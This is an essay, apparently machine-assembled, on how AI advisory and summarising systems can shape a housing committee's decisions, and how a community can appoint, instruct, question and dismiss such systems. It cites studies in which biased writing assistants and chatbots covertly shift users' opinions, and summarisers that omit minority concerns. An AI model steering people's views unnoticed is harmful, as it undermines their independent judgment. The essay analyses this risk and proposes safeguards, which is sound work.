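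The second figure doesn't follow from the numbers beside it. They say the share of indefensible decisions fell from 5.66 to 2.72 per cent, which is a reduction of 52 per cent. Their table gives 2.76 per cent, which makes it 51. The table's risk reductions do fit another formula:

1 − (coverage × indefensible rate ÷ 6.08%)

For the chosen thresholds, the formula gives 1 − (0.774 × 2.76 ÷ 6.08), or 64.9 per cent, and it also reproduces the results for the looser and stricter settings. "Risk reduction" therefore seems to count every decision that the gate sends to a person as free of risk. By that measure, a gate that automated nothing would reduce risk by 100 per cent. The 6.08 per cent baseline doesn't match the 5.66 per cent in the text, and the table's coverage of 77.4 per cent of communities seems inconsistent with 165 out of 270, which is 61 per cent.

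The more cautious interpretation is that automated decisions in the communities that pass are about half as likely to be indefensible. Even this estimate depends on the auditor's judgment. In a check with 121 people and 30 cases, human ratings correlated with the auditor's at 0.66, which is encouraging but far from perfect.

Defensible decisions can also differ from what a community wants. In about 80 per cent of the cases where moderators had removed a post and the AI would have kept it, the auditor found the AI's choice defensible. Some of those moderators were probably applying unwritten norms. A gate based on the written rules would leave those norms unenforced unless the community added them to the rules first.

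Fuller rules reduce ambiguity. O'Herlihy and Català audited 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer forum, against three versions of the same rules. With only the rule titles, the ambiguity index was 18.2 per cent, above the gate's limit. Adding a few sentences of description and examples under each title lowered it to 8.8 per cent, which was within the limit, and using the full text lowered it to 7.4 per cent. The added detail would also help human moderators.

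Before using the gate, the housing committee would have to change it to calculate the index for refusals separately. If the auditor judged every case correctly, the system would score 0.95 across all applications and pass the 0.90 test, but it would score only 0.75 on refusals. Similarly, with only the rule titles, 32 per cent of r/AskReddit's removals were ambiguous, compared with 18.2 per cent of all decisions.

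Like any second check, the auditor would also have to work from the applicants' original documents, not from the software's readings of them.

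## How advice can settle a matter before the vote

An advisory system that can only read and draft can still largely determine the committee's decision before its seven members vote. It can influence which matters reach the agenda, which options members see, what they learn about residents' comments and the wording of the motion.

Suppose an English council owns the estate, and its housing committee is about to vote on a new allocation policy. Residents have sent 900 comments. In 27 of them, residents point out that the draft would let ground-floor flats go to tenants who can manage stairs, which would leave wheelchair users with nowhere to live.

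### Agendas and options

A committee that meets monthly may have time for ten items. If software ranks 40 proposals by how many residents raised them, a problem that affects only wheelchair users could rank below parking and stay off the agenda for years. The members would see ten sensible items and have no reason to suspect anything was missing. People have seriously proposed using AI at this stage. *Agora* (2026), for example, cites a list of eleven uses for AI in citizens' assemblies, the first of which is support for setting the agenda.

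Even the order of items can decide the result. Suppose the seven members can afford one improvement and rank the choices like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lifts | Boilers | Ramps |
| 2 | Boilers | Ramps | Lifts |
| 2 | Ramps | Lifts | Boilers |

The committee prefers lifts to boilers by 5 votes to 2, boilers to ramps by 5 to 2, and ramps to lifts by 4 to 3. If it votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option will win. Whoever sets the order can therefore pick the winner without changing anybody's mind. Voting theorists have known about such cycles since the eighteenth century. They occur only with some mixes of preferences, and the committee can stop the order from mattering by having members rank all the options at once.

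Leaving an option off the list is simpler and works whatever the members prefer. If the system offers the committee only the old policy and the new one, the committee does not vote on a version of the new policy that keeps ground-floor flats for people who need them.

### Drafting and persuasion

The committee could call the same motion "a fairer allocation policy" or "ending priority for disabled tenants on the ground floor". An AI draft may also change the views of the person who asked for it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

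Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. When participants wrote about social issues with biased autocomplete, their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*), so the effect isn't limited to questions on which people have barely formed a view. Participants didn't notice the shift. Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce it (Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*).

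*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. People who write with an AI assistant shift from searching their own memory for ideas to judging and extending the ideas on the screen. A secretary starting from a blank page might remember the neighbour who can't use the stairs, but with a draft in front of her she is more likely to check whether its sentences are right.

These researchers chose the assistant's bias. An ordinary assistant may lean less, or in no consistent direction, so the experiments show only that a slanted draft can sway its user. Who controls the system's instructions therefore matters a great deal.

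Members may also discuss the motion with a chatbot before the meeting. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports large experiments on political issues that examined how persuasion varied with "information density", the number of factual claims a chatbot makes. A member who is given twenty claims in favour of the new policy may feel well briefed, but she still needs to check them and ask for those against it.

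Warnings seem to work better in open conversation than with autocomplete. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which had instructions to stay truthful and tried to talk them out of a view that most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party, so the warning may have kept some of them from correcting a mistaken view. A general warning about bias doesn't help the committee tell good advice from bad.

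### What a summary leaves out

Few members will read 900 comments, so most will know them through a summary. The best-tested British tool for this is Consult, built by the government's Incubator for AI. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every response. The official record, DSIT's *Consult*, correctly states that the tool makes no policy decisions, but the tool does affect what decision-makers learn about the responses.

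For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked its work on 87,738 responses about disability benefits. In the main phase, each reviewer saw a response with the tool's themes already ticked, and left them unchanged 73 per cent of the time. The evaluators also calculated an F1 score, which combines *recall*, the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found, with *precision*, the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted:

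F1 = 2 ÷ (1/recall + 1/precision)

If a resident complains about both rent and a lack of ground-floor flats, and the tool finds only the complaint about rent, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and the score is 0.67. Consult averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer. When two reviewers checked the same responses, they scored only 0.710 against each other.

The Incubator concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process, but the comparison favours the tool because all the reviewers started from its answers. If two reviewers each change a quarter of those answers, with no overlap, each agrees with the tool 75 per cent of the time and with the other reviewer only 50 per cent of the time, even if every change was an improvement. A fairer test would have people assign themes without seeing the tool's choices.

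Consult is good at finding the most common themes. Reviewers' corrections moved a theme by only half a place in the rankings on average. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, found nearly identical rankings for a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, with an F1 score of 0.76. The tool did no worse on responses from disabled people (a score of 0.819) than on those from people without a disability (0.815).

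But the ranking test left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses. The wheelchair problem appears in 3 per cent of the estate's comments, so the tool could miss it and still pass. Reviewers also marked 4.5 per cent of responses as raising something that wasn't on the list of themes. At that rate, about 40 of the estate's 900 comments would fall outside the list, and these could include all 27 about the wheelchair problem, though the Incubator finds the rate reassuringly low. When reviewers made changes, they added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so the tool's usual mistake was to leave something out.

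Prose summaries have a similar weakness. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarized Americans' opinions. On two questions, with 1,000 opinions each, all 18 models represented people who thought they held a minority view less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for a question about tariffs but was only about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. Randomly chosen groups showed almost no gap, so group size alone doesn't explain it. The scores came from another AI model whose ratings matched human ones only moderately (a correlation of about 0.48), and the tested models are now old.

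There was less than 10 per cent overlap between people who felt they were in a minority and people whose comments were unusual. Software that searches for unusual comments will therefore miss many residents who feel that nobody listens to them.

Two good models can also organise the same comments differently. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a rule about what American shops must stock to accept food stamps. The models were 93 to 96 per cent accurate in judging whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. But when they named the main argument in their own words, all four agreed on the theme for only 1.4 per cent of comments. One model labelled a shop worker's complaint "small store burden", while another labelled it "inventory waste". Giving the models a fixed list of themes raised full agreement to 30 per cent. Neither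 label is wrong, but an official who reads about waste may offer a different remedy from one who reads about small shops.

Residents may also use AI to write their comments, and *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that this help changes how readers see writers and their views. A frightened tenant's comment might reach the summariser already rewritten as a calm paragraph about accessibility.

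The old system also has problems. Overney (2025) notes in *Designing for Constructive Civic Communication* that residents often feel they send comments "into a void". Officials struggle to analyse the comments they receive. A summary that covers most concerns is better than leaving the comments unread.

### AI that helps a group agree

AI can also help people find a position they share. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the "Habermas Machine". Members of a small group, usually five people, each write an opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the leading statements. The members then rank these themselves and criticise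 the winner, and the system writes new versions.

In a test with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were not professionals but fellow participants with some training and the promise of a bonus. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after using the machine, but did not rise among people who only read one another's opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the machine's first statements and 36 per cent after the criticism. However, outside raters saw no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether their statements included the minority view.

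A process that helps people agree can also change how they vote. In an assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements caused such shifts, so people may have reconsidered their views. But the machine doesn't check facts, so it can help a group agree on a mistaken belief that all its members share.

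Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that a fair election among draft statements isn't enough if the drafts are poor. The original machine had no special method for making its drafts represent the group. They also warn that seeking approval from a very large group could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing people into tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages.

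That makes the process easier to inspect, but it could disadvantage the wheelchair users. If the estate divided its 900 comments at random among 90 tables, only about three tables would have two or more of the 27. At the other tables where the problem came up, only one person in ten would have raised it. If each table kept only points with at least two supporters, nearly all mention of the problem would be dropped in the first round.

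According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe argues that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation organised around consensus. For the allocation policy, a clear record of why members disagree may be more useful than a sentence everyone can accept.

An AI that asks questions may carry less risk than one that writes the answer. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a public policy. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those after the video and 0.27 higher than those after reflection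 alone, and groups that disagreed gained most. The same AI model asked the questions and scored the discussions, which is a slight weakness, but people and another model gave similar scores when they checked.

Even this chatbot affected when people made up their minds. Those who used it changed their opinions before they met the group, while the others changed theirs after the discussion. If committee members used it, they might have a better meeting, but they would have made more of the decision privately beforehand.

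*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide a total of $7,200 in real donations among charities. Each discussion lasted five minutes. The AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. A shift of that size would move £11,000 of a £200,000 repairs budget. The finding was exploratory and 5.5 points was the largest of several shifts, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

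Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because it felt more inclusive, although participation was no more equal than before by the researchers' measures. A committee that judges its AI facilitator by asking members whether they felt heard could therefore get very positive answers even if the facilitator is changing how the money is allocated.

### The English duty to consider responses

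Under English law, a public body that consults, even when it has no duty to, must follow the Gunning principles, which are named after a 1985 case about schools in Brent and were endorsed by the Supreme Court in 2014. The body must consult while its proposals are still formative, explain them well enough for people to respond intelligently, and give people enough time to respond. It must then conscientiously consider the responses before it decides.

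Councillors can give responses conscientious consideration without reading every one or following the majority. Decision-makers may rely on a summary. In a 2005 judgment about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal held that a minister must know enough to ensure that nothing legally relevant is left out, and that facts known only to officials didn't count as known to the minister.

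The judges were considering summaries by civil servants, but their reasoning applies at least as well to summaries by software. Reading an AI summary can satisfy the duty if the summary includes every point that matters to the decision. If it omits the wheelchair problem, the members don't know about it, even though all 27 comments are in the system. The council would struggle to call the omission trivial, because the Equality Act 2010 separately requires it to have due regard to the needs of disabled people.

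A point can matter even if only one resident raises it. That resident may be the only person to notice that the draft policy breaks the law. A summary that reports only the ten most common themes could leave this out, so it is a poor basis for a lawful decision even if its percentages are accurate.

A body can also fail by making up its mind before it consults people. Colombia's government published its final AI roadmap six days after a consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content intact, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025). Software can now sort thousands of responses in an afternoon, so a quick decision is weaker evidence than before that nobody considered them. A written note of what the body changed, and why it rejected the other suggestions, would be better evidence that it considered the responses.

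The Gunning principles bind public bodies. A private co-operative mainly has to follow its own rules, though it could sensibly adopt the same four principles.

### What a random sample can catch

Members can test a summary by reading some of the comments in full. If *k* of the 900 comments raise a problem, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

1 − C(900 − *k*, *n*) ÷ C(900, *n*)

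where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For the wheelchair problem, *k* is 27, and a sample of 100 finds it about 96 per cent of the time. For rarer problems the chance falls quickly:

| Comments that raise the problem | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 96% | over 99% |
| 10 | 69% | 98% |
| 3 | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 11% | 33% |

The committee would have to read about 568 comments to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a problem that three people raised, so it might as well read them all.

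Reading a sample of the comments is a good way to detect a summary that distorts residents' overall opinion. If the summary puts support for the policy at 70 per cent but only half of 100 sampled comments support it, something is wrong, because the margin of error is about nine percentage points. The sample also shows members how residents express their views, which a table of themes cannot do.

There is a 96 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one relevant comment, but the reader may not notice it. On average, the sample will contain three of the 27 relevant comments. If she recognises the problem in only half of the comments that mention it, her chance of finding it drops to about 79 per cent. She might also dismiss a single comment as one person's complaint. Any serious point she finds that is missing from the summary should therefore trigger a search of all 900 comments.

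A person, rather than the advisory system, should draw the sample from the original comments and their attachments. Even a perfect sample can't include residents who never commented, perhaps because the form was online and they don't use the internet. It also won't reveal an option that the committee left off the list.

The members should also read different comments. If all seven read the same 100, they have a 30 per cent chance of finding the problem that three people raised, whereas reading a separate 100 each would cover 700 comments and raise the chance to about 99 per cent for the same effort. Consult's reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response. Even at a minute per comment, the seven members could divide up all 900 and finish in a little over two hours. For a consultation this small, they should do that and use the AI summary to put together what they have read. Sampling makes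 more sense for a city with 50,000 responses.

### Further safeguards

Each claim in the summary should link to the comments behind it, so that members can check that "many residents want shorter waiting lists" reflects comments from more than four people and that the software didn't invent it. Links don't show which comments the summary left out, so the system should also list every comment that no claim cites. If the 27 wheelchair comments are on that list, someone can find them in minutes.

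The committee also needs a list of minority points, however few people raised them. Each entry should give the point, the number of people who raised it and a short quotation. Software can draft the list, but a person should check it against the uncited comments, and nobody should delete an entry just because it is unpopular. With Consult, officials can remove themes before the tool assigns them to comments. This helps them merge duplicates, but it also makes it easy to drop an awkward complaint. Publishing the removed themes would discourage officials from doing so.

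Members should write down their own options before they see the system's list, just as they should judge an application before they see the system's recommendation. Any member should be able to add an option until the vote, and a fixed number of residents, say 20, should be able to put a matter on the agenda however the software ranks it. One supporter and one opponent of the motion could agree on its wording and state plainly who would lose by it. If they can't agree, the committee can vote on the wording first.

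A second, independent summary can show what the first one left out. It should start from the original comments and use a different model, because Najera and colleagues found that switching models changed the themes more than rewording the instructions did. The committee should see both versions and focus on where they differ, instead of asking a third model to merge them. The 18 models' shared weakness on minority views suggests that two models can still leave out the same people, so a resident who opposes the policy could write one of the summaries instead.

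## Making the advisory system answerable to the community

A committee can insist on a second summary, or a list of the comments the first one left out, only if it controls the software. Often it has little control, because someone else wrote the program, chose its settings and keeps its records. Residents may first hear of the software when they receive a letter.

Software has no job or reputation to lose, so it can't answer for its advice as an official can. An advisory system is *answerable* to a community when the members, or people they can vote out, hold four powers over it:

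- to *appoint* it, which includes deciding not to have one
- to *instruct* it, by setting its aims, weights and limits
- to *question* it, by finding out what it recommended, on what basis and how often it was wrong
- to *dismiss* it and still get the work done

### Who holds the four powers

Contracts differ, but suppose the estate's manager buys the housing committee a standard subscription to allocation software. The powers would probably end up like this:

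| Power | Who would hold most of it | What residents would have |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint | The manager, who signs the contract | A line in the annual accounts |
| Instruct | The supplier, through the model and its default instructions, and staff, through the settings | A vote on the allocation policy, at best |
| Question | The supplier, which stores the logs, and staff, who see the screen | A right to ask for their own data |
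| Dismiss | The manager, subject to a notice period | A vote against the committee |

Nobody in this example has behaved badly. But if residents voted out all seven members, the new committee would inherit the same contract and settings, and perhaps files that only the supplier's program can open.

### A welfare tool in a Dutch city

Staff may have to justify disagreeing with the software. In one Dutch city, caseworkers use a program called Avola to help decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people have written to match the benefit laws, and a caseworker makes the final decision. A legal adviser from a civil society group suggested that caseworkers might feel too short of time to disagree with Avola, and might have to justify each disagreement in a report that quality-assurance staff check. Nobody observed this happening, but if it does, caseworkers have to defend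 their decision only when they reject Avola's recommendation.

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) make this suggestion in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, which doesn't name the city. They worked with eight people: four city staff, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office and two people from civil society organisations. After interviews with the staff and a workshop with the outsiders, six of the eight spent three hours correcting a map of the people, rules and institutions that control Avola. De Troya and colleagues then used the map and a method engineers developed for industries such as aviation to work out how a claimant could wrongly lose benefits. No claimants, caseworkers or programmers took part, so the results can show what outsiders couldn't find out, but not how often people are harmed.

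The map started from the city's algorithm register, which lists 18 systems in use. The entry for Avola named its data sources and the laws it applies, explained how to complain, and stressed that the caseworker has the final say. It also had a "yes" next to the assessments of risks to privacy and to fundamental rights, but didn't include the findings or the names of those involved, and the civil society staff couldn't tell whether the assessments still applied to the current version.

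The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, which asked how the city measured errors. The city had replied that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Nobody was tracking error rates, so it is unclear how the city knew this. The register also left out who holds power over the tool. City staff explained that the aldermen, senior politicians who report to the council, commission both Avola and the register. They approve or reject a system largely based on their own staff's assessments. One civil society participant asked whom the outside contractor that built Avola answers to.

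### What registers reveal

In 2021, Rotterdam's auditors warned that a city welfare algorithm could give biased results, for example by using a proxy for low literacy, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The city accepted all six of their recommendations, according to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *Gekleurde technologie* (2021). The council then asked for a second investigation, and Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* describes its criticism as considerably milder. But de Troya and colleagues report that the auditors still couldn't tell whom the city's algorithm register was meant to inform. A claimant needs to know why she lost her benefit and a journalist may want error rates, but a short entry rarely helps either of them.

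Many AI systems are never entered in a register. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 national organisations and found only 5 per cent of them in the national register. Excluding the 167 experimental systems raises the share to only about 8 per cent.

People can ask for the missing information, but they may wait a long time. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, sent information requests to the ten largest Dutch cities, and eight missed the legal deadline. An internal evaluation by Gemeente Rotterdam, the city government, found that staff were often unsure how to handle requests about algorithms. They also sometimes struggled with councillors' questions, partly because some algorithms were hard to see and because of fear within the organisation.

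Registers do help by pushing an organisation to find out what software it is running. The housing committee could make its entry useful to outsiders too by including a few results. Half a page would be enough to state what the system recommends, who approved it and until when, what share of its refusals the last blind check found wrong, how many planted errors the reviewers caught, and who to ring with questions.

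### A vote, a brief and published instructions

The power to appoint matters most before anyone has signed a contract. Too many American state leaders start with how to use AI and never properly ask whether to use it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026). On the estate, the members' meeting should choose between real alternatives, such as the software, a part-time clerk for the same money, or no change. The tests that institutional oversight requires would give members evidence for that vote.

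If community members choose the software, they should also vote on a written brief that sets out the system's task, the decisions it must not take part in, the test scores it must reach, the person responsible for it and the date its approval expires. The committee should attach the brief to the contract, because otherwise the supplier has no duty to follow it.

The brief must also rank the aims, because they can conflict. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel toezegging wethouder Struijvenberg over Rapport Rekenkamer Rotterdam kleur bekennen* (2024), written after the city's second audit, proposed a guided session with councillors to choose and rank the values that should govern its algorithms. On the estate, the members might decide that avoiding wrongful refusals matters more than speed, and the supplier would then know how to handle a doubtful payslip.

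The committee should then publish the prompt, settings and model version, with a dated record of each change and who approved it. Some suppliers will refuse to reveal their own default instructions. The committee can partly compensate by keeping a fixed set of 50 fictional applications and rerunning them after every update. If the recommendations change, members know that something else has changed, even if the supplier won't tell them what.

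### Residents who set the weights

The best-documented attempt to let people affected by an algorithm write its rules is *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a year-long project with the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue. The charity's volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to shelters, food pantries and other nonprofits. Its dispatchers picked a recipient for each donation, and one dispatcher might handle more than 100 on a busy day. They often chose a convenient recipient, and a fifth of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. The staff were unsure how to balance a short drive against greater need.

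The researchers built 23 models of what people thought was fair: three for staff, eight for recipient organisations, six for volunteers and six for donors. The method had four steps:

1. Each participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get the food. The descriptions covered factors such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the time since the last donation.
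2. A program worked out the weights that best explained each person's choices. Person *i*'s score for recipient *x* is *β*ᵢ · *x*, which means multiplying each factor by that person's weight for it and adding up the results.
3. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who finished every session, ten preferred the model that the program had learned and five preferred their own rule.
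4. For each donation, all 23 models rank the recipients. If there are *m* recipients, the one in place *k* on a list gets *m* − *k* points, a system known as the Borda count. The dispatcher sees the 12 with the highest totals and makes the choice.

Nearly all participants thought some groups should count for more. On average they gave the staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. That works out to about 15 votes out of 100 for each staff member and three for each recipient representative. If three staff members agreed on a choice between two recipients, they would need the support of only two of those representatives to outvote the other 18 participants. The participants chose this arrangement themselves and had sensible reasons, since the staff know the whole operation, but it left the charity with much of the power to instruct the system.

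The researchers tested the result on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone gets the same) to 100 (one recipient gets everything), fell from 68 under the human dispatchers to 42. More food went to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These figures come from a simulation that included only some of the practical limits dispatchers face.

The exercise also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives, since some volunteers gave need just as much weight. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poorer areas, but favoured short trips when she chose between pairs. Whoever picks the method can therefore influence the weights, so it is safer to use both methods and show people where the results differ.

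The charity now uses a ranking called Suggested Nonprofits, which keeps some of the factors from the research but apparently not the participants' power to weigh them. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, the tool removes nonprofits that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. Dispatchers still make the choice. The ranking leaves out local data on food insecurity because the data has gaps. Food Rescue Hero, which runs the platform, credits the university research but doesn't mention any voting by volunteers, donors or recipients.

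The charity has since adopted a language model that sorts volunteers' feedback. *RescueLens* (2025) reports that, in tests, the model caught 96 per cent of the issues it was meant to detect, and 71 per cent of its flags were correct. It let staff concentrate on the 0.5 per cent of donors behind more than 30 per cent of volunteers' problems. The model is a good way to find complaints, but staff decide what to do about them.

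The housing committee could run a shorter version of the Pittsburgh exercise. Fifteen residents and 15 recent applicants would spend 90 minutes comparing pairs of fictional applicants. They would then see which 60 households the weights derived from their choices would have put at the top of last year's list, and the members' meeting would vote on those weights. A lawyer should check the list of factors beforehand. *WeBuildAI* left out addresses and types of organisation because they might suggest the race, sex or age of the people served and lead to biased answers.

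### Logs and a residents' panel

People need access to the log to question the system's advice. The contract should let the committee copy the whole log at any time without asking the supplier. Each applicant should be able to see the entries about their own case. Other residents should not read a neighbour's medical letters, so someone has to review the general pattern across cases on their behalf.

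Rotterdam gave a similar job to an advisory board, which started work in August 2022 and reports on its work to the council, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Jaarverslag Algoritmeadviesraad 2022-2023* (2024). A housing estate could use a panel of 12 people chosen by lot, six of them residents and six recent applicants, including at least two whom the committee refused. The panel would read a sample of log entries with the names removed, question the supplier once a year and publish a short report. It should also be able to put the system's suspension on the agenda of a members' meeting, because otherwise the committee could ignore its findings.

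A lottery can miss small groups. If 3 per cent of the people in the draw use wheelchairs, a panel of 12 has only a 31 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.97¹²). The committee should reserve a seat for any group that the system could harm in a way particular to that group.

### An expiry date and a yearly drill

Approval of the advisory system should end automatically after a year unless the members vote to renew it. If approval continues until somebody objects, a busy committee will probably never review it. The contract must also let the committee leave each year, with its files in a format that other software can open, because a committee tied to a three-year subscription will be reluctant to let approval lapse after one year.

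After a few years with the software, committee members may have forgotten how to decide applications by hand, and then they couldn't stop using it even if the contract let them. A yearly drill would keep them in practice. For one month, they would decide all the applications, about 100, using only exported files and the written policy. They would normally read about 20 of these files anyway, because the system recommends refusing them, so the drill would add about 80 files and 40 hours of work, or just under six hours per member.

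The drill would quickly reveal practical problems, such as a missing password or an export that leaves out attachments. It would also show how people now perform without advice. If they refuse more applicants who qualify than the reviewed system does, that is a good reason to renew the approval.

### Local AI with an end date

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green, an ethicist at Oxford, would apply such limits to AI much more widely. In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green (2025) set out six principles for an approach they call Civic AI. *Civic AI*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, traces these principles partly to the political theorist Joan Tronto's work on care. The last principle, symbiosis, bears most directly on dismissal. Tang and Green want many small systems, each serving a particular community, instead of one powerful system for everybody. They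 call each small system a *kami*, after the Japanese word for the spirit of a place.

Under the rules of Civic AI, every system has a set purpose, a cap on its resources and an end date, and nobody can widen its scope without new authority. When a system is retired, someone else takes over its duty. The Living Library's *Civic AI* describes the aim as systems that a community can "own, inspect, correct, and switch off". These nearly match the four powers, although owning a system is more demanding than appointing one.

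The proposal is persuasive about what a community should be able to do, but so far it is more a manifesto than a tested design. The Oxford institute cites vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation process, as proof. vTaiwan is good evidence that large groups can find common ground online, but it didn't test an AI system with a built-in end date. Tang and Green also hope for an AI that treats its own shutdown as success, though Civic AI acknowledges that such properties require deliberate engineering. A housing committee doesn't need to rely on the system's attitude if it controls the account and the contract.

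Running AI locally may be cheaper than many committees expect. Tang has used a laptop for three years to run and adjust a model that drafts emails, and says this takes 16 gigabytes of memory. With a local model, no supplier can change the system overnight or cut it off. But somebody has to install updates and protect 1,200 people's documents, and a small model might misread more payslips than a large one. The committee should run the same tests on the local model before switching.

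### Control over the data

A community can lose control of its data even if it controls the system. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or impaired vision. AI image generators often portray disabled people badly, so each organisation assembled 400 photographs to help improve the generators. Such photographs could be misused, as people have already used AI to invent influencers with Down's syndrome and sell sexual content.

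After interviews and a webinar on copyright, each organisation wrote its own licence by adapting clauses from Creative Commons, a family of standard licences. The organisations could set permitted uses, restrict use by particular industries and require respectful portrayal. They still worried about how to discover breaches and enforce the terms. They were also choosing only the conditions of release, because the project had already asked them to release the finished photographs openly.

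The housing committee is in a stronger position, because it deals with one supplier it can identify and stop paying. Its contract should forbid the supplier to train models on applicants' files or share the files, and require it to delete them when the contract ends. The committee should also send as little information as possible. For example, it may need to tell the supplier that an applicant can't climb stairs, but it rarely needs to include the diagnosis.

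### Time, turnout, expertise and gaming

On the estate, these measures would take 181 hours of people's time: 45 for the evening on weights, 96 for four two-hour panel meetings and 40 for the drill. The committee would already be spending about 386 hours on reading files, looking into disputed facts, second readings, a blind check and planted errors. That brings the total to about 567 hours, only 33 fewer than the 600 it would take to read every application once without the software.

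That comparison makes the software look a little worse than it is, since a careful committee would also want second readers and agreed weights if people did all the work. But members should see the figures before they vote, and they might reasonably decide that the system isn't worth having. They can save time by setting new weights only when the policy changes. This would also reduce the risk of fatigue, which *The Right to AI* (2025) links to repeated consultations that lead to nothing.

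Open invitations tend to attract people with time and confidence. All but one of the Pittsburgh participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey had at least a bachelor's degree. Nobody who ate the food took part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent these people and planned to include them later.

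The housing committee has contact details for all its applicants, so it can include them. It needs to, because residents deciding alone might vote for extra points for anyone with family on the estate, which would help their own children and shut out newcomers. Drawing names by lot and paying people for their time would make both the panel and the evening on weights more representative, though some people will still decline.

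Lack of expertise is a problem for small bodies. According to the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), even Dutch councillors doubt that they know enough about AI, and the few local audit bodies that examine AI systems do so only sporadically. But many of the best questions about Avola required no knowledge of programming. One participant asked what the city did with incident reports, and another asked whether claimants could tell which data it was using. None of the Pittsburgh participants had a background in programming either. Security is harder for amateurs to judge, so several co-operatives could share the cost of an outside adviser.

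Publishing the weights can also help people cheat. An applicant who knows that overcrowding earns points might list a cousin who lives elsewhere. *WeBuildAI* argues that strategic behaviour would be virtually impossible in Pittsburgh, because each person's model affected many unpredictable decisions. That argument covers the people who set the weights, but not applicants who lie about their circumstances. The estate has better protection because members check the documents behind the top 60 files before they offer a home. The committee can publish what counts and by how much without revealing how it picks files for fraud checks. Some apparent gaming is just applicants learning which payslip to send, which helps everyone.

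### A version for a body with no technical staff

A small housing co-operative could manage with five rules:

1. Before anyone signs a contract, the members' meeting votes on a one-page brief. Its approval lasts 12 months.
2. A named member, who doesn't work for the supplier, answers residents' questions about the system.
3. The supplier agrees in writing to disclose the instructions and settings, give 30 days' notice of changes, provide the files and the log in a format that ordinary office software can open, and never train on them.
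4. Three people chosen by lot, at least one of them a former applicant, each read eight complete records twice a year, with names removed. They report to the members' meeting.
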